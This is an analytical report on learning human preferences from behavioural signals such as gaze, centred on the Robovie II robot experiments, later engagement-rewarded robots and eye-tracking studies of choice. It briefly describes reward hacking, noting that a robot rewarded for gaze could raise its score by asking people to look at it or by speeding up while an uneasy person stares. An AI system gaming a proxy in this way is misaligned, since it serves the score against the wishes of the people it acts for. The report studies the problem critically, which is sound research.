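# Behavioural signals as a stand-in for human preference, and the people for whom they mean the opposite

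## Signals, preferences and rewards

A robot adjusts its movements to the person in front of it, and its program counts every look at the robot as approval. One visitor stares at the robot because it moves too fast for comfort. The program records the stare as approval, so the robot keeps moving fast.

Many machines learn what people want indirectly, from what they do. Online feeds count clicks, robots track faces, and chatbots can learn from the tone of a reply. This works because most people's behaviour reflects what they want. But for some people the same behaviour signals the opposite wish, so a system built around the majority consistently acts against what they want. To see how this happens, it helps to distinguish what the person does, what the person wants, and the number the machine is designed to increase.

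### From a stare to a number

A behavioural signal is something a person does that a machine can measure, such as glancing, clicking, smiling, stepping backwards or not answering. A preference is what the person would rather have, which a machine cannot record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective and comparative evaluation, in which somebody prefers one thing to another, such as tea to coffee, or a slow robot to a fast one.

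The latent reward is the person's true satisfaction with an outcome. It is called latent because the learning system cannot observe it directly. For example, a diner's enjoyment of a meal is a latent reward, and it may differ from what the diner tells the waiter. The restaurant cannot measure enjoyment, so it might count empty plates instead. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. When someone works hard to raise a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the quantity it stands in for. This is called Goodhart's law, or reward hacking when a learning system is raising the proxy.

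Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions and keeps to those that score well. The reward function is the rule that turns measurements into the score. A parent who gives a child a star for each made bed is using a simple reward function. A policy is the rule a system or person uses to choose what to do in each situation. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey" and "slow down when someone stands within a metre" are both policies.

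*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) divides the process of learning from human feedback into steps. First, an interface takes a measurement from a button, slider or sensor. A translation algorithm then assigns the measurement to a target, the stretch of machine behaviour it concerns, and gives it a value, such as −1, 0 or +1. The system uses many of these pairs of targets and values to estimate the reward function, and searches for the policy that scores highest on that estimate.

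The camera measures several seconds of gaze from the staring visitor. The translation algorithm assigns this gaze to the robot's last few movements and gives it a positive value. Fast movement therefore scores highly in the estimate, and the policy becomes to move fast. The camera measured the gaze correctly and the search found a high-scoring policy, so the only error was in the translation.

The translation algorithm needs, but lacks, the visitor's signal convention, which is the way that particular person turns liking, dislike or indifference into behaviour. The convention need not be deliberate, and the person may never have noticed it.

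Metz and colleagues concede in a footnote that where people judge by taste, and do so inconsistently, there may be no true latent reward function for a machine to estimate. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score every possible outcome. It matters less for the visitor and the robot, because that argument requires only that the visitor is worse off with the fast robot than with a slower one.

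### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an evaluation a person gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a press on a button marked "good". Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as an evaluation, such as a half-eaten meal, or a grimace at a household robot that is cleaning the wrong way. In Metz and colleagues' scheme, the two differ in the translation step. A rating is already a value and can pass through unchanged, but a grimace has to be interpreted with a statistical model, which requires an assumption about what grimaces mean.

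Researchers define "implicit feedback" differently. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reserves the term for evaluative signals, including facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures, that people naturally give off in social interaction without intending explicit communication. It notes that other researchers use the term for what a person implies by giving no feedback at all. Metz and colleagues class even a spoken complaint as implicit, because a machine has to interpret the words. Intention is the more useful test where a signal may mean the opposite of what it is taken to mean. Someone who presses "good" knows that the press will count and can choose the button that matches their opinion, whereas the staring visitor may not know that the stare counts and so may have no reason to correct it.

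The main reason to use implicit signals despite that risk is that people give too little explicit feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites studies of TAMER, a method in which a person trains a software agent by rewarding or punishing its actions, typically with key presses. Trainers in those studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little afterwards. A system that depends on key presses therefore gets too little guidance for most of the time it is in use.

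Asking for more ratings interrupts the activity that the system is supposed to improve. A robot that stopped every few seconds to ask whether it was standing too close would be a poor companion. People may not have a ready answer either, because they adjust personal space and eye contact mostly without thinking, according to Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot read small body signals instead of asking.

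*DQN-TAMER* (2018) argues that robots which infer feedback from natural reactions could keep learning for as long as they are in use. Its example is a robot pet that learns from its owner's voice, so the owner would not have to study a manual first. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, lists among the advantages of implicit methods that people can train the machine without learning how, and that natural interaction may tire them less.

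These good reasons explain why designers keep using facial expressions and clicks, but they have no bearing on whether the designer has interpreted the behaviour correctly.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Economists have long argued over the same question, but about purchases rather than stares. Earlier economists explained people's choices by the pleasure they expected, but nobody could accurately measure pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting afresh, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and defining preference by choice itself. In the simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, X is at least as good as Y for a person who chooses X from a set of options that includes Y. This definition, called revealed preference, makes no reference to the person's state of mind.

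Samuelson used the idea of revealed preference for different purposes. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, cites a reading on which Samuelson tried in his 1938 paper to derive the theory of demand without unobservable quantities, while in a 1948 paper he used a person's choices to construct their indifference map, a chart showing which bundles of goods they rank as equal. The second project is closer to what the designer of a learning system does, since it uses behaviour to reconstruct something else.

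Amartya Sen challenged the approach in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), arguing that choice alone does not reveal preference, because other things, including moral rules, also shape what people choose. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Lehtinen gives, two players each choose Dove or Hawk. Both get 3 if both play Dove, and both get 2 if both play Hawk. If they differ, the Hawk player gets 4 and the Dove player gets 1. Each player therefore gets more by playing Hawk, whatever the other does. Suppose a player expects the other to play Dove and plays Dove too, out of loyalty. An observer who infers preference from the choice alone will conclude that the player prefers 3 to 4, but the player may want the 4 and give it up to follow a rule.

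A later example of Sen's, from 1993, is better known. A guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are several. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains that this conflicts with the theory's "weak axiom", under which someone who has chosen one option over another must not reverse that choice on another occasion when both are available. The guest breaks the axiom but is being sensible, because the guest likes apples and does not want to appear greedy. Anyone who saw only the last apple left untouched might well conclude that the guest did not want it, when in fact the guest did.

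Defenders of revealed preference reply by building the motive into the description of the option. On this view, taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several, and a loyal player is not really facing the payoffs in the table. The game theorist Ken Binmore similarly argues that considerations of the kind Sen raises belong in the payoffs from the start. Lehtinen rejects much else in Binmore's account but finds this requirement reasonable, and I think it is reasonable too, as bookkeeping.

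But it helps only an observer who already knows about the manners or the loyalty, and a machine monitoring the fruit basket lacks that information.

Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. People's choices depend on what they expect to result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of the case against reducing preference to choice. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline has chosen the article based on a false idea of what was in it.

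Most economists never adopted Samuelson's proposal in its radical form, though philosophers still dispute whether preferences are states of mind or only patterns in choice. The second view is little help to a robot designer. If a preference were only a pattern in behaviour, the designer could define the staring visitor as preferring the fast robot, and the robot would have made no mistake. The robot can have misread the visitor only if the preference is something apart from the stare.

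Signals such as gaze are also weaker evidence of preference than choices are. The obvious reading of someone taking an apple is that they want it, unless manners or some other motive interferes. A stare can accompany interest, pleasure, alarm or confusion, with no obvious reading among them, so the designer has to make assumptions about what it means. Later work on reward learning formalised this dependence on assumptions as an impossibility theorem.

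### Noisy, absent, weaker and inverted signals

A signal can fail in several ways, and the remedies differ. A simple formula helps to separate them. Suppose the strength of a person's signal equals their satisfaction multiplied by some factor, plus random noise. The designer assumes the factor is positive and about the same for everyone.

A noisy signal has the right factor and a large disturbance. *DQN-TAMER* describes a demonstration system in which a neural network classifies facial expressions from a camera, and warns that the network's errors cause the agent to mistake positive feedback for negative, or the reverse. If such a network reads four smiles in five correctly, a hundred smiles yield about eighty positive values and twenty negative ones, so the total is still positive. More observations therefore help if the errors are random, but an error that recurs every time with the same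 person's face does not average out.

Some people do not give the signal at all, and for them the factor is zero. A person with complete facial paralysis may be delighted with a robot but never smile at it. Watching the face for longer will not help, so the system needs another source, such as speech or a button. Until then, the system may mistake the missing smile for indifference or displeasure.

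In others the signal is weaker, with a factor that is positive but small. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016) studied how people react while teaching a robot a task. Participants smiled and nodded when the robot behaved correctly and frowned or looked away when it didn't, but some were noticeably more expressive than others. A reserved teacher's faint smile still indicates approval, and the system can correct for its faintness by comparing each person's reactions with their usual range. Without that correction, expressive teachers will have more influence on what the robot learns.

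This report is about inverted signals, where the factor is negative. The system treats a rise in the signal as a sign of liking, but in some people the signal rises with dislike, or the other way round. Examples are the staring visitor and someone who laughs when embarrassed. An inverted signal may be as strong and regular as anybody else's. Rescaling it does not change its direction, and more observations only increase the system's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

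Inversion is also hard to spot from the recordings. The 2016 study of robot teachers reported some incongruent behaviour that made positive and negative feedback harder to tell apart. A smile after a robot's mistake could be a one-off or that person's habit, and telling which takes repeated observation of the same person and some independent knowledge of what they wanted. A person may also invert only some signals, for example by staring at what is unpleasant but smiling, like most people, at what is pleasant.

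An inverted signal does the most damage when a system acts on it. The visitor stares, so the robot speeds up. The higher speed makes the visitor more uneasy, so the visitor stares longer and the score rises again.

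## A robot that took gaze as a sign of comfort

Robovie II was a humanoid robot that learned how close to stand, how fast to move and how often to meet a person's eyes. It learned by monitoring the person's body and treated a steady gaze as a sign of comfort, but at least one participant looked at the robot more when she disliked what it was doing. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues first described the experiment in 2005 in *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, and a journal version followed in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2008.

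The idea came from how people behave with each other. Two people in conversation shift their distance and eye contact until neither is uncomfortable, and different people settle at different values. Mitsunaga and colleagues wanted the robot to do its share of the shifting. They gave it six adjustable settings: three distances for different kinds of interaction, the extent to which it met the person's gaze, a waiting time, and the speed of its movements. Over 30 minutes the robot tried out variations and kept moving towards the ones that scored well on this reward function:

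R = −0.2 × (the person's movement in millimetres) + 500 × (the share of time the person spent looking at the robot)

Someone who looks at the robot for a whole trial without moving scores 500, the maximum. Each metre of movement subtracts 200 points, so moving half a metre lowers the score as much as looking away for a fifth of the trial.

### Where the plus and minus signs came from

The signs in the formula follow the results of an earlier experiment with the first Robovie. In *Numerical Analysis of Body Movements on Human-Robot Interaction* (2003), Kanda, Imai and colleagues had 26 university students each spend ten minutes with the robot, which could shake hands, hug, play rock-paper-scissors and do exercises. Twelve infrared cameras tracked markers on the student and the robot to within about a millimetre. The students rated the robot on five seven-point scales, such as kind to frightening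 and likeable to dislikeable, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one score.

Students who made more eye contact tended to give higher scores, with a correlation of +0.57, where +1 is a perfect match. Copying the robot's arm movements had a similar correlation, at +0.54. Students who moved about more tended to give lower scores, at −0.32, and how near they stood had almost no correlation with their scores. The Robovie II formula included eye contact and movement but not copying.

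The evidence for the minus sign was weak. With 26 people, Kanda and colleagues counted a correlation as significant from 0.3297 upwards, and the one for movement fell just short. That threshold is lenient, since the usual two-sided test would require about 0.39. The correlation for eye contact is well above both thresholds.

Even a strong correlation of this kind shows only that people who looked more tended to like the robot more than other people did. The reward function works only if a person who looks more than she did a minute ago likes the current settings better. The first can be true without the second. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but almost anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes.

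Personality alone could produce the group pattern. Kanda and colleagues gave their students a 120-question personality test and found that the more outgoing ones moved about less (a correlation of −0.43) and rated the robot higher (+0.51). If outgoing people tend to stand still and like robots, movement will predict liking across the group, but a robot that gets a shy person to stand still has not made that person like it. These personality results are only a hint, because about 12 of the 96 correlations in that analysis passed the threshold, and roughly ten would do so by chance.

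Kanda and colleagues tried to estimate how each student felt from moment to moment. They combined seven body measurements in an equation that accounted for 59% of the variation in the students' scores, then applied it second by second during each of the robot's behaviours. The exercise routine scored highest and tickling lowest, and they took this plausible ranking as support for the method. But one of the seven measurements was copying the robot's arm movements, which people do in an exercise routine, so the routine would have scored well whether or not anyone enjoyed it. They also had no second-by-second ratings from the students to compare with the estimates.

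The measure of gaze also changed between the two studies. In 2003 it was mutual eye contact, which the researchers inferred when the student's head and the robot's head pointed towards each other. The 2008 reward counts the time the person spends looking at the robot. Unlike mutual eye contact, watching something doesn't need cooperation from both sides, and people also watch things that worry them.

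Kanda and colleagues raised two cautions that also apply to the robot that came next. They expected the equation to need different weights for a different age group or culture, and they doubted that a robot could keep people's opinion of it high for long by always switching to whatever scored best.

### How the robot searched

Robovie II used a form of policy gradient learning, in which a system makes small changes to its policy, measures the effect on the reward, and moves the policy in the direction that increased the reward. The robot's policy was the list of six settings, and it searched for better values in rounds.

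1. The robot starts from its current settings and generates ten variations. In each one, every setting goes up a step, goes down a step or stays the same, at random.
2. It interacts with the person using each variation in turn, and computes the reward for each.
3. For each setting, it sorts the ten trials into three groups, according to whether that setting was higher, lower or unchanged, and takes the average reward of each group.
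4. If the unchanged group did best, the setting stays where it is. Otherwise it moves towards whichever of the other two groups did better, and moves further if the difference was larger.
5. The robot starts another round from the new settings.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot moved faster in three of the ten trials and the average reward was 430. The average was 380 in the four trials where its speed was unchanged, and 350 in the three where it moved more slowly. The fast group's average is 80 points higher than the slow group's, so the robot speeds up. The distances and the gaze setting also varied in those trials, and the method relies on their effects roughly cancelling out within each group. This approach needs fewer trials because the same ten are used to adjust all six settings.

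It is also noisy. Each group holds only three or four trials, and a person who walks a metre during one of them lowers that trial's score by 200 points. The students in the 2003 experiment covered an average of 35 metres in ten minutes, or nearly 60 millimetres a second. At that rate, ten seconds of ordinary shuffling would take off around 117 points under the later formula. Some of the robot's moves will therefore be due to chance, and it needs several rounds to correct them.

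The search finds settings that raise the reward, whether or not a higher reward means that the person is more comfortable.

### Partial success for eleven of twelve

Mitsunaga and colleagues analysed 12 people, comparing the settings the robot reached for each person with the preferences that person stated. They assessed convergence separately for each parameter, since a robot may find the right distance for somebody and still move too fast. They judged the adaptation at least partly successful for 11 of the 12, but found no significant change in how far the settings were from people's stated preferences.

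The second result is more informative. "At least partly" is a generous standard when there are six settings. If it means that one or more of them ended near the person's preference, luck could account for many of the successes. Suppose each setting had a one in three chance (an invented figure) of ending near the preference at random. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 91%, or about 11 people in a group of 12. So I read the experiment as showing that a robot can run this kind of search live, with a real person, in half an hour. It remains unclear whether people ended up with a robot they liked better.

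Part of the difficulty was finding out what people liked. Mitsunaga and colleagues discuss two participants, subjects 5 and 7, whose true preferences were hard to establish. This is a problem for any such study. The robot read body signals because people may not have a ready answer about distance and eye contact, and they may not have one when a researcher asks either. If the robot's final setting differs from the stated preference, either could be wrong.

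The team softened its claim between versions. In 2005 they wrote that an experiment with twelve subjects had shown adaptation to individual preferences, but in the 2008 version they called the experiment a pilot study.

### Subject 3 and the people left out of the analysis

Subject 3 stared at the robot when it moved faster than she liked. Her gaze was an inverted signal, as defined in the previous section, at least for speed. The formula scored her stare the same as a contented look.

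An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the search. Suppose she looks at the robot 60% of the time when it moves at a speed she likes, and 90% of the time when it moves too fast. She moves her body equally little in both cases.

| Invented example | Comfortable speed | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the robot | 60% | 90% |
| Gaze term (500 × share) | 300 | 450 |
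| Difference in reward | | +150 |

The fast trials score 150 points more, so the robot speeds up and starts the next round from the higher speed. She could cancel the difference by moving an extra 75 centimetres per trial, but she has no reason to know that. Backing away is the obvious response to a robot that moves too fast, and it would help her here, but it doesn't protect someone who freezes. The effect has a limit because gaze cannot exceed 100% of the time. Once she stares continuously, going faster no longer raises the score, but nothing in the gaze term lowers the speed either.

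Subject 3 may instead have stared because fast movement attracts the eye. Many people may look longer at a quick robot arm whether they enjoy it or not. If so, the formula is biased towards speed for everyone, and the bias was just easiest to notice in her. One participant is not enough to settle which explanation is right, but both lead to the same bad outcome for her.

Another of the six settings, how much Robovie II met people's gaze, could raise the score in a similar way. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* describes an experiment in which people looked back at a robot more often when it looked at their faces more often. Robovie II could therefore get more gaze by giving more, even from someone who looked back out of politeness or unease. The paper also mentions research linking gaze towards a robot to how uncanny people found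 it, as well as to how likeable and warm.

Mitsunaga and colleagues analysed 12 of their 15 participants, excluding three who voiced discomfort but neither looked away from the robot nor moved. The robot could not adapt to these three because, under the formula, somebody who stands still and watches it scores close to 500 at any speed and any distance. All ten trials in a round therefore score nearly the same, and the small differences between them are chance. The standard version of the algorithm still takes a step of fixed size, so the robot would keep changing its settings at random while its score stayed nearly perfect.

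Unlike subject 3, whose gaze changed with the robot's speed but in the wrong direction, these three showed no change in gaze or movement, so reversing the sign would not have helped them. They said they were uncomfortable, which was good evidence, but the reward function had no term for speech.

Leaving out people on whom a method cannot work is reasonable when testing whether the search functions at all, but much less so when estimating how many people such a robot would suit. Counting all 15 people lowers the success rate from 11 in 12 (92%) to 11 in 15 (73%), and a museum or care home would want to know the lower figure.

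The method depends on several assumptions, two of which are plainly simplifications. The first is that everyone expresses comfort and discomfort through the same signals, and that each signal means the same thing for everyone. This was not true of Subject 3 or the three excluded people. The second is that a person's preferences stay constant throughout the session, since the robot compares trials from different minutes as though they came from the same moment. This fails if a participant gets used to the robot or bored with it.

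Mitsunaga and colleagues concluded that people who react differently need different reward functions. Their robot learned separate settings for each participant but judged them all by one reward function derived from averages, so personalisation made things worse for anyone whose reactions didn't fit that function. For subject 3, the robot searched for the speed at which she stared most, which was the speed that suited her least, whereas a fixed, moderate speed might have annoyed her only a little.

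A designer who knows what a person's signals mean can easily write a different reward function for that person. For subject 3, the designer could give gaze a negative weight when adjusting speed and perhaps keep it positive for distance. But the researchers knew what her stare meant because they could compare it with her preferences, which the robot didn't have.

The experiment is too small to show how common such people are. Three of the 15 participants were excluded, which is 20%, but with so few people the plausible range runs from about 4% to 48%. Subject 3 is a single case, from one half-hour session with one robot. Her case shows that the reversal can happen in an ordinary volunteer, but not how often it does.

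### Robots that have learned from engagement since

Later robots have mostly worked with crowds of strangers, and researchers have often measured engagement, a loose term for how willing someone is to carry on interacting. *Learning on the Job* (2022), a typical example, describes a tour guide robot in a museum in Lincoln, England, whose reward came from a model trained to estimate visitors' engagement in real time. After a couple of months, the robot's visitors saw 22.8% more items per tour and were 30% more likely to finish it. Those are real gains for the museum, but the results would look the same if some visitors stayed because they felt rude walking off.

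Some designers include a penalty for discomfort directly in the robot's reward. In *Can User-Centered Reinforcement Learning Allow a Robot to Attract Passersby*, Ozaki, Ishihara and colleagues (2019) had a small robot in an office entrance call out to people walking past. The robot inferred each person's comfort from their position and head angle, and lost points if they seemed less comfortable after it acted. After three days of learning, the proportion of correct decisions about whom to call rose from 32% to 81%. But the researchers never asked passers-by how they felt. The study assumed that calling someone who did not then use the robot's service caused discomfort, so a person who enjoyed the greeting and walked on counted as a failure. The robot also learned a single policy for everyone.

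The meaning of a turned head can even depend on the robot's job. Raggioli, D'Asaro and Rossi (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Approaching Behavior*, designed a robot to check on older people at home, including people with dementia, without distracting them. The robot receives a reward when the person takes no notice of it. This is sensible when the person is absorbed in making coffee, but the robot is also rewarded when someone ignores it out of dislike. Raggioli and colleagues write that people in this situation may be averse to the robot's presence. They trained the robot in simulation, where the person's level of disengagement was a random number from a range set by the activity and the robot's distance. The simulated person could be ironing or watching television, but had no individual way of reacting.

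So designers can and do choose whether gaze counts as a positive or a negative signal, but they base that choice on the task. The robot studies of 2025 and 2026 show more clearly what this approach misses.

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, changing only the reward between conditions. The robot chose among six ways of speaking, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with short or detailed answers. In one condition, a success was a visitor rating of at least six out of seven. In another, it was a conversation of at least two turns, intended as a measure of engagement. The robot came to favour normal speed when rewarded for ratings, and slow, short answers and fast, detailed ones when rewarded for turns. The differences were modest: on the engagement measure,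 fast, detailed speech succeeded in 59.8% of conversations, against 55.6% for normal-speed, short speech.

Song and colleagues combined all the visitors in a condition into one running estimate. They had little choice, since most people use a mall robot only once. They did find that the best style varied with the situation, such as whether the visitor was alone, and they suggest that future robots might remember individuals.

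Other researchers have tried to measure comfort itself from the eyes. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) had 19 people chat with Ameca, a 187-centimetre humanoid with a silicone face, at four distances from two metres down to half a metre. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their comfort after each chat. To test whether models could read comfort in a stranger, the researchers trained them on 18 people and tested them on the nineteenth. The best model was right 67% of the time. Its published scores imply that 49 of the 76 test cases belonged to the more common category, so always choosing that category would have been right 64% of the time, only slightly less often than the model.

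The most useful feature in that model was the smallest size the pupil reached, whereas in a similar experiment with two humans in conversation, the most useful feature was a statistic about where people looked. Kushina and colleagues hope such measurements will eventually guide adaptive robots. Given these figures, a robot that stepped closer whenever the model predicted comfort would often be wrong, and a person whose eyes behaved unusually would have no way to correct it.

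People also disagree about the behaviour that a reward for engagement would encourage. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot assistants in a simulated hospital storeroom, where 32 volunteers played a nurse collecting items for a patient. The first robot followed the person everywhere, offered help whenever they turned or changed position, and asked them to look at it when they spoke. The second mostly waited until the person spoke or faced it. Participants rated the first as clearly more intrusive, at 2.88 against 1.91 on a five-point scale. Yet 14 preferred it, 15 preferred the quieter one, and three had no preference. Those who liked the first robot agreed that it intruded, but described it as better company in an unfamiliar place.

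A robot that used one of these behaviours with everybody would give about half of them the one they liked less. Average engagement scores would not show this, because they were almost identical, at 3.64 and 3.57. Gaze would also be a poor guide, because, as Hriscu and colleagues point out, a person busy with a task may look away from a robot and still be glad to have it there. A robot rewarded for gaze could also easily raise its score by asking people to look at it, as the insistent robot did.

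If a short questionnaire could predict which robot a person would prefer, a designer could choose the reward function in advance. Bo, Hriscu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits*, looked for such predictors in the same experiment. None of the five personality traits they measured significantly predicted preference. Gender did, with men more likely than women to prefer the insistent robot, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to enormous. They recommend tailoring the robot's behaviour to each user.

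None of these recent systems has the individual reward functions that Robovie II's designers called for in 2008. One hospital assistant followed fixed rules and the other left most of its decisions to a large language model, but neither learned from a reward. The mall robot learned from everyone at once, and the eye-tracking models were built to find a single rule that would hold for all 19 people. Robovie II at least learned each person's settings separately.

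## What looking longer means in choice experiments and for autistic people

The idea that people look longer at what they like has better support in laboratory studies of choice than in studies of robots. People choosing between two snacks usually look back and forth a few times and tend to pick the one they looked at longer. But this finding is about what people choose, and they can choose something without liking it.

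### The attentional drift-diffusion model

The best-known model of this link comes from *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010). In the experiment, 39 people rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then chose between pairs of them 100 times while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person then ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly picked trial, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

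The attentional drift-diffusion model describes each decision as a running score that starts at zero. The score moves up as evidence for the left snack accumulates and down as evidence for the right one does, with some random noise. The person chooses the left snack when the score reaches +1 and the right one when it reaches −1. Gaze matters because the snack that the person is not looking at counts for less. While the person looks left, the score changes every millisecond by this rule:

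new score = old score + d × (value of left − θ × value of right) + noise

Here d sets the speed of the decision, and θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the snack the person isn't looking at gets. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if it is 0, that snack doesn't count. When the person looks right, θ multiplies the value of the left snack instead. The best fit for the group was a θ of 0.3.

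Suppose someone rates the snack on the left 5 and the one on the right 8. While they look left, the bracket equals 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 2.6, so the score drifts towards the left snack even though they like it less. While they look right, it equals 0.3 × 5 − 8 = −6.5, so the score moves towards the right snack, and faster. They will usually choose the right snack, but may well choose the left one if they happen to spend most of the time looking at it. Participants chose the snack they had rated higher 78% of the time.

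In this model, looking at something helps cause the choice. People looked first at the better snack no more often than chance, but they looked first at the left one 74% of the time. Those who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often (correlation 0.38). A system that treated gaze as liking would record these people as preferring whatever is on the left.

The formula also implies that when people dislike both options, looking at one pushes them towards choosing the other. If both snacks rate −5, the bracket while the person looks left is −5 + 1.5 = −3.5, which favours the right. Krajbich and colleagues used only neutral or appealing foods, but *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites earlier studies in which people chose unpleasant items less often the longer they looked at them. The rule that more gaze means more liking is therefore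 least reliable for things people dislike, which are what a machine most needs to avoid doing.

### Whether gaze comes before or after the decision

Researchers still disagree about how much looking influences choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two predictions of the model by reanalysing six earlier snack experiments, including the original one.

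The discount θ reduces a large value by more than a small one. At θ = 0.3, a snack worth 10 loses 7 points when the person looks away, and a snack worth 1 loses 0.7. The last look before a choice should therefore matter more when both snacks are appealing, but it did not in any of the four datasets that allowed the test. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they rated lower will have looked at it for longer than usual, because the extra looking has to outweigh their preference. Their looking times showed no such difference.

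Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people often decide first, then look at the chosen snack before pressing the key. This would explain why the last look usually falls on the chosen snack, and why people look at it even more in the fifth of a second after the key press. However, in trials where people looked back and forth two or three times, a longer first look at a snack was also associated with choosing it, which this explanation does not predict. They conclude that gaze reflects both the process of deciding and the decision itself.

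A brain-imaging experiment supports the view that some of the link between gaze and choice arises earlier. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, 20 people chose between two lotteries with snacks as prizes. They learned about the lotteries by watching a series of sample draws, so each decision could take up to about a minute. Longer gaze at a lottery's draws predicted choosing it, even when the analysis excluded the final draw before the choice.

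Both explanations cause problems for a machine that learns from gaze. If eyes follow decisions, gaze shows what the person has decided to pick, for whatever reason. If looking also influences decisions, a machine that draws attention to an option can make people choose it more often without making them like it more.

These experiments also measure how people divide their gaze between two options they are comparing, such as a crisp packet and a chocolate bar. Robovie II's reward instead counted the total time a person spent looking at one robot, and someone who looks at a robot for 90% of a session may have nothing else to look at.

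### How much people differ

The link between gaze and choice varies widely between people. The evidence comes from four experiments with 118 participants in total, three with snacks and one with judgements about the angles of lines. After allowing for how much people valued each item, looking at it longer than at the alternatives raised the chance of choosing it by an average of 24 percentage points. The effect for individuals ranged from −11 to +72 points.

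About 98% of participants had a positive score. The other two did not show the usual link, and at least one of them showed the reverse. That reversal may be due to chance, because someone who made 100 choices, as most participants did, could score −11 even if gaze had no effect on them. With 118 people, a few scores should fall well below the average by chance alone.

A version of the drift-diffusion model was fitted to each person separately, but this does not show whether the link is reversed for some of them. Taking gaze into account improved the fit for 109 of the 118 people. The parameter that plays the role of θ ranged from 0.97 (almost no influence of gaze) down to −1.03 (a very strong influence). But the fitting procedure did not allow values above 1, where an item would count for more when the person looked away from it, so someone with a reversed link would appear to have no link.

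People whose choices followed their gaze most closely tended to choose their own highest-rated item less often. Their gaze predicts their choices well, but their choices are a poorer guide to what they like.

Some differences in gaze have little to do with what is on the screen. In *Preference elicitation reveals stable individual differences in costs of saccadic eye movements*, Thomas and Rothkopf (2026) repeatedly asked people to look at one of two targets. Everyone preferred shorter eye movements, but people differed in their preferences about features such as direction, and each person's preferences stayed much the same from day to day. Someone could therefore look at a robot more just because it is standing on the side where they tend to look.

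### Looking longer at the snack to reject

In most of these experiments people had to select the item they liked, so it was impossible to tell whether their gaze followed the liking or the selecting. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*.

Hungry volunteers bid up to £3 for each of 60 snacks, under auction rules that rewarded honest bids. They then made 240 choices between pairs. In half of these, they selected the snack they would rather eat, and in the rest they selected the one they would rather not eat, knowing that this amounted to choosing the other. Each picture was visible only while the person looked at it, so nobody could use peripheral vision to inspect a snack.

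When people were choosing which snack to eat, they looked longer at the one they valued more, but when they were choosing which to reject, they looked longer at the one they valued less. In both tasks, looking longer at a snack made them more likely to select it, whether to eat or to reject.

A second experiment used circles filled with dots, which nobody had any reason to like or dislike. The 32 participants looked longer at the fuller circle when they had to find the one with more dots, and at the emptier circle when they had to find the one with fewer. Sepulveda and colleagues conclude that people look at whatever is relevant to their current goal. That may be something they like or something they want to get rid of.

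The snack results come from 31 of 40 volunteers. The researchers excluded most of the others for using too little of the bidding or confidence scales, and two for not following the change of instructions. That makes sense in a study of the instructions' effect. The results are averages, so they do not show that every volunteer's gaze reversed.

The journal's reviewers pointed out that Kovach and colleagues had already reported the reversal in 2014, in a similar experiment where people picked an item to keep or to discard. Sepulveda and colleagues had acknowledged the overlap only in an appendix, and they then moved the discussion into the main text. The finding is more credible because two teams obtained it independently.

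The final look usually lands on the selected item, but it could not account for the whole effect. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the last two looks from every trial.

The two experiments gave different results for the first moments of a choice. In the 2014 study, people looked more at the valuable item for the first few hundred milliseconds, whichever task they were doing. Sepulveda and colleagues found no early preference, perhaps because their participants could see only one snack at a time. If the earlier result holds up, a first glance might be a better sign of liking than total looking time, but designers cannot yet rely on that.

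The same explanation may apply to subject 3, who stared at Robovie II when it moved too fast, since a person who might need to get out of a robot's way has good reason to watch it. Nobody has tested this in her case, and snacks on a screen are very different from a moving robot. But in the snack experiment, the instructions alone were enough to make people look longer at what they liked less, so an unusual personality isn't needed to explain it.

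This makes things harder for a designer who wants to give each person a separate reward function. The volunteers alternated between choosing and rejecting in blocks of 40 trials, so the meaning of their gaze changed several times in one session. A robot that had correctly learned what a person's gaze meant in one task could misread it in the next. The designer would have to account for what the person was trying to do as well as who they were.

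### Eye contact in autism

Many autistic people make less eye contact than others. A robot that treats gaze as a sign of comfort would give them low scores regardless of how they felt about the robot. Researchers disagree about why they make less eye contact, with some attributing it to discomfort and others to a lack of interest in eyes.

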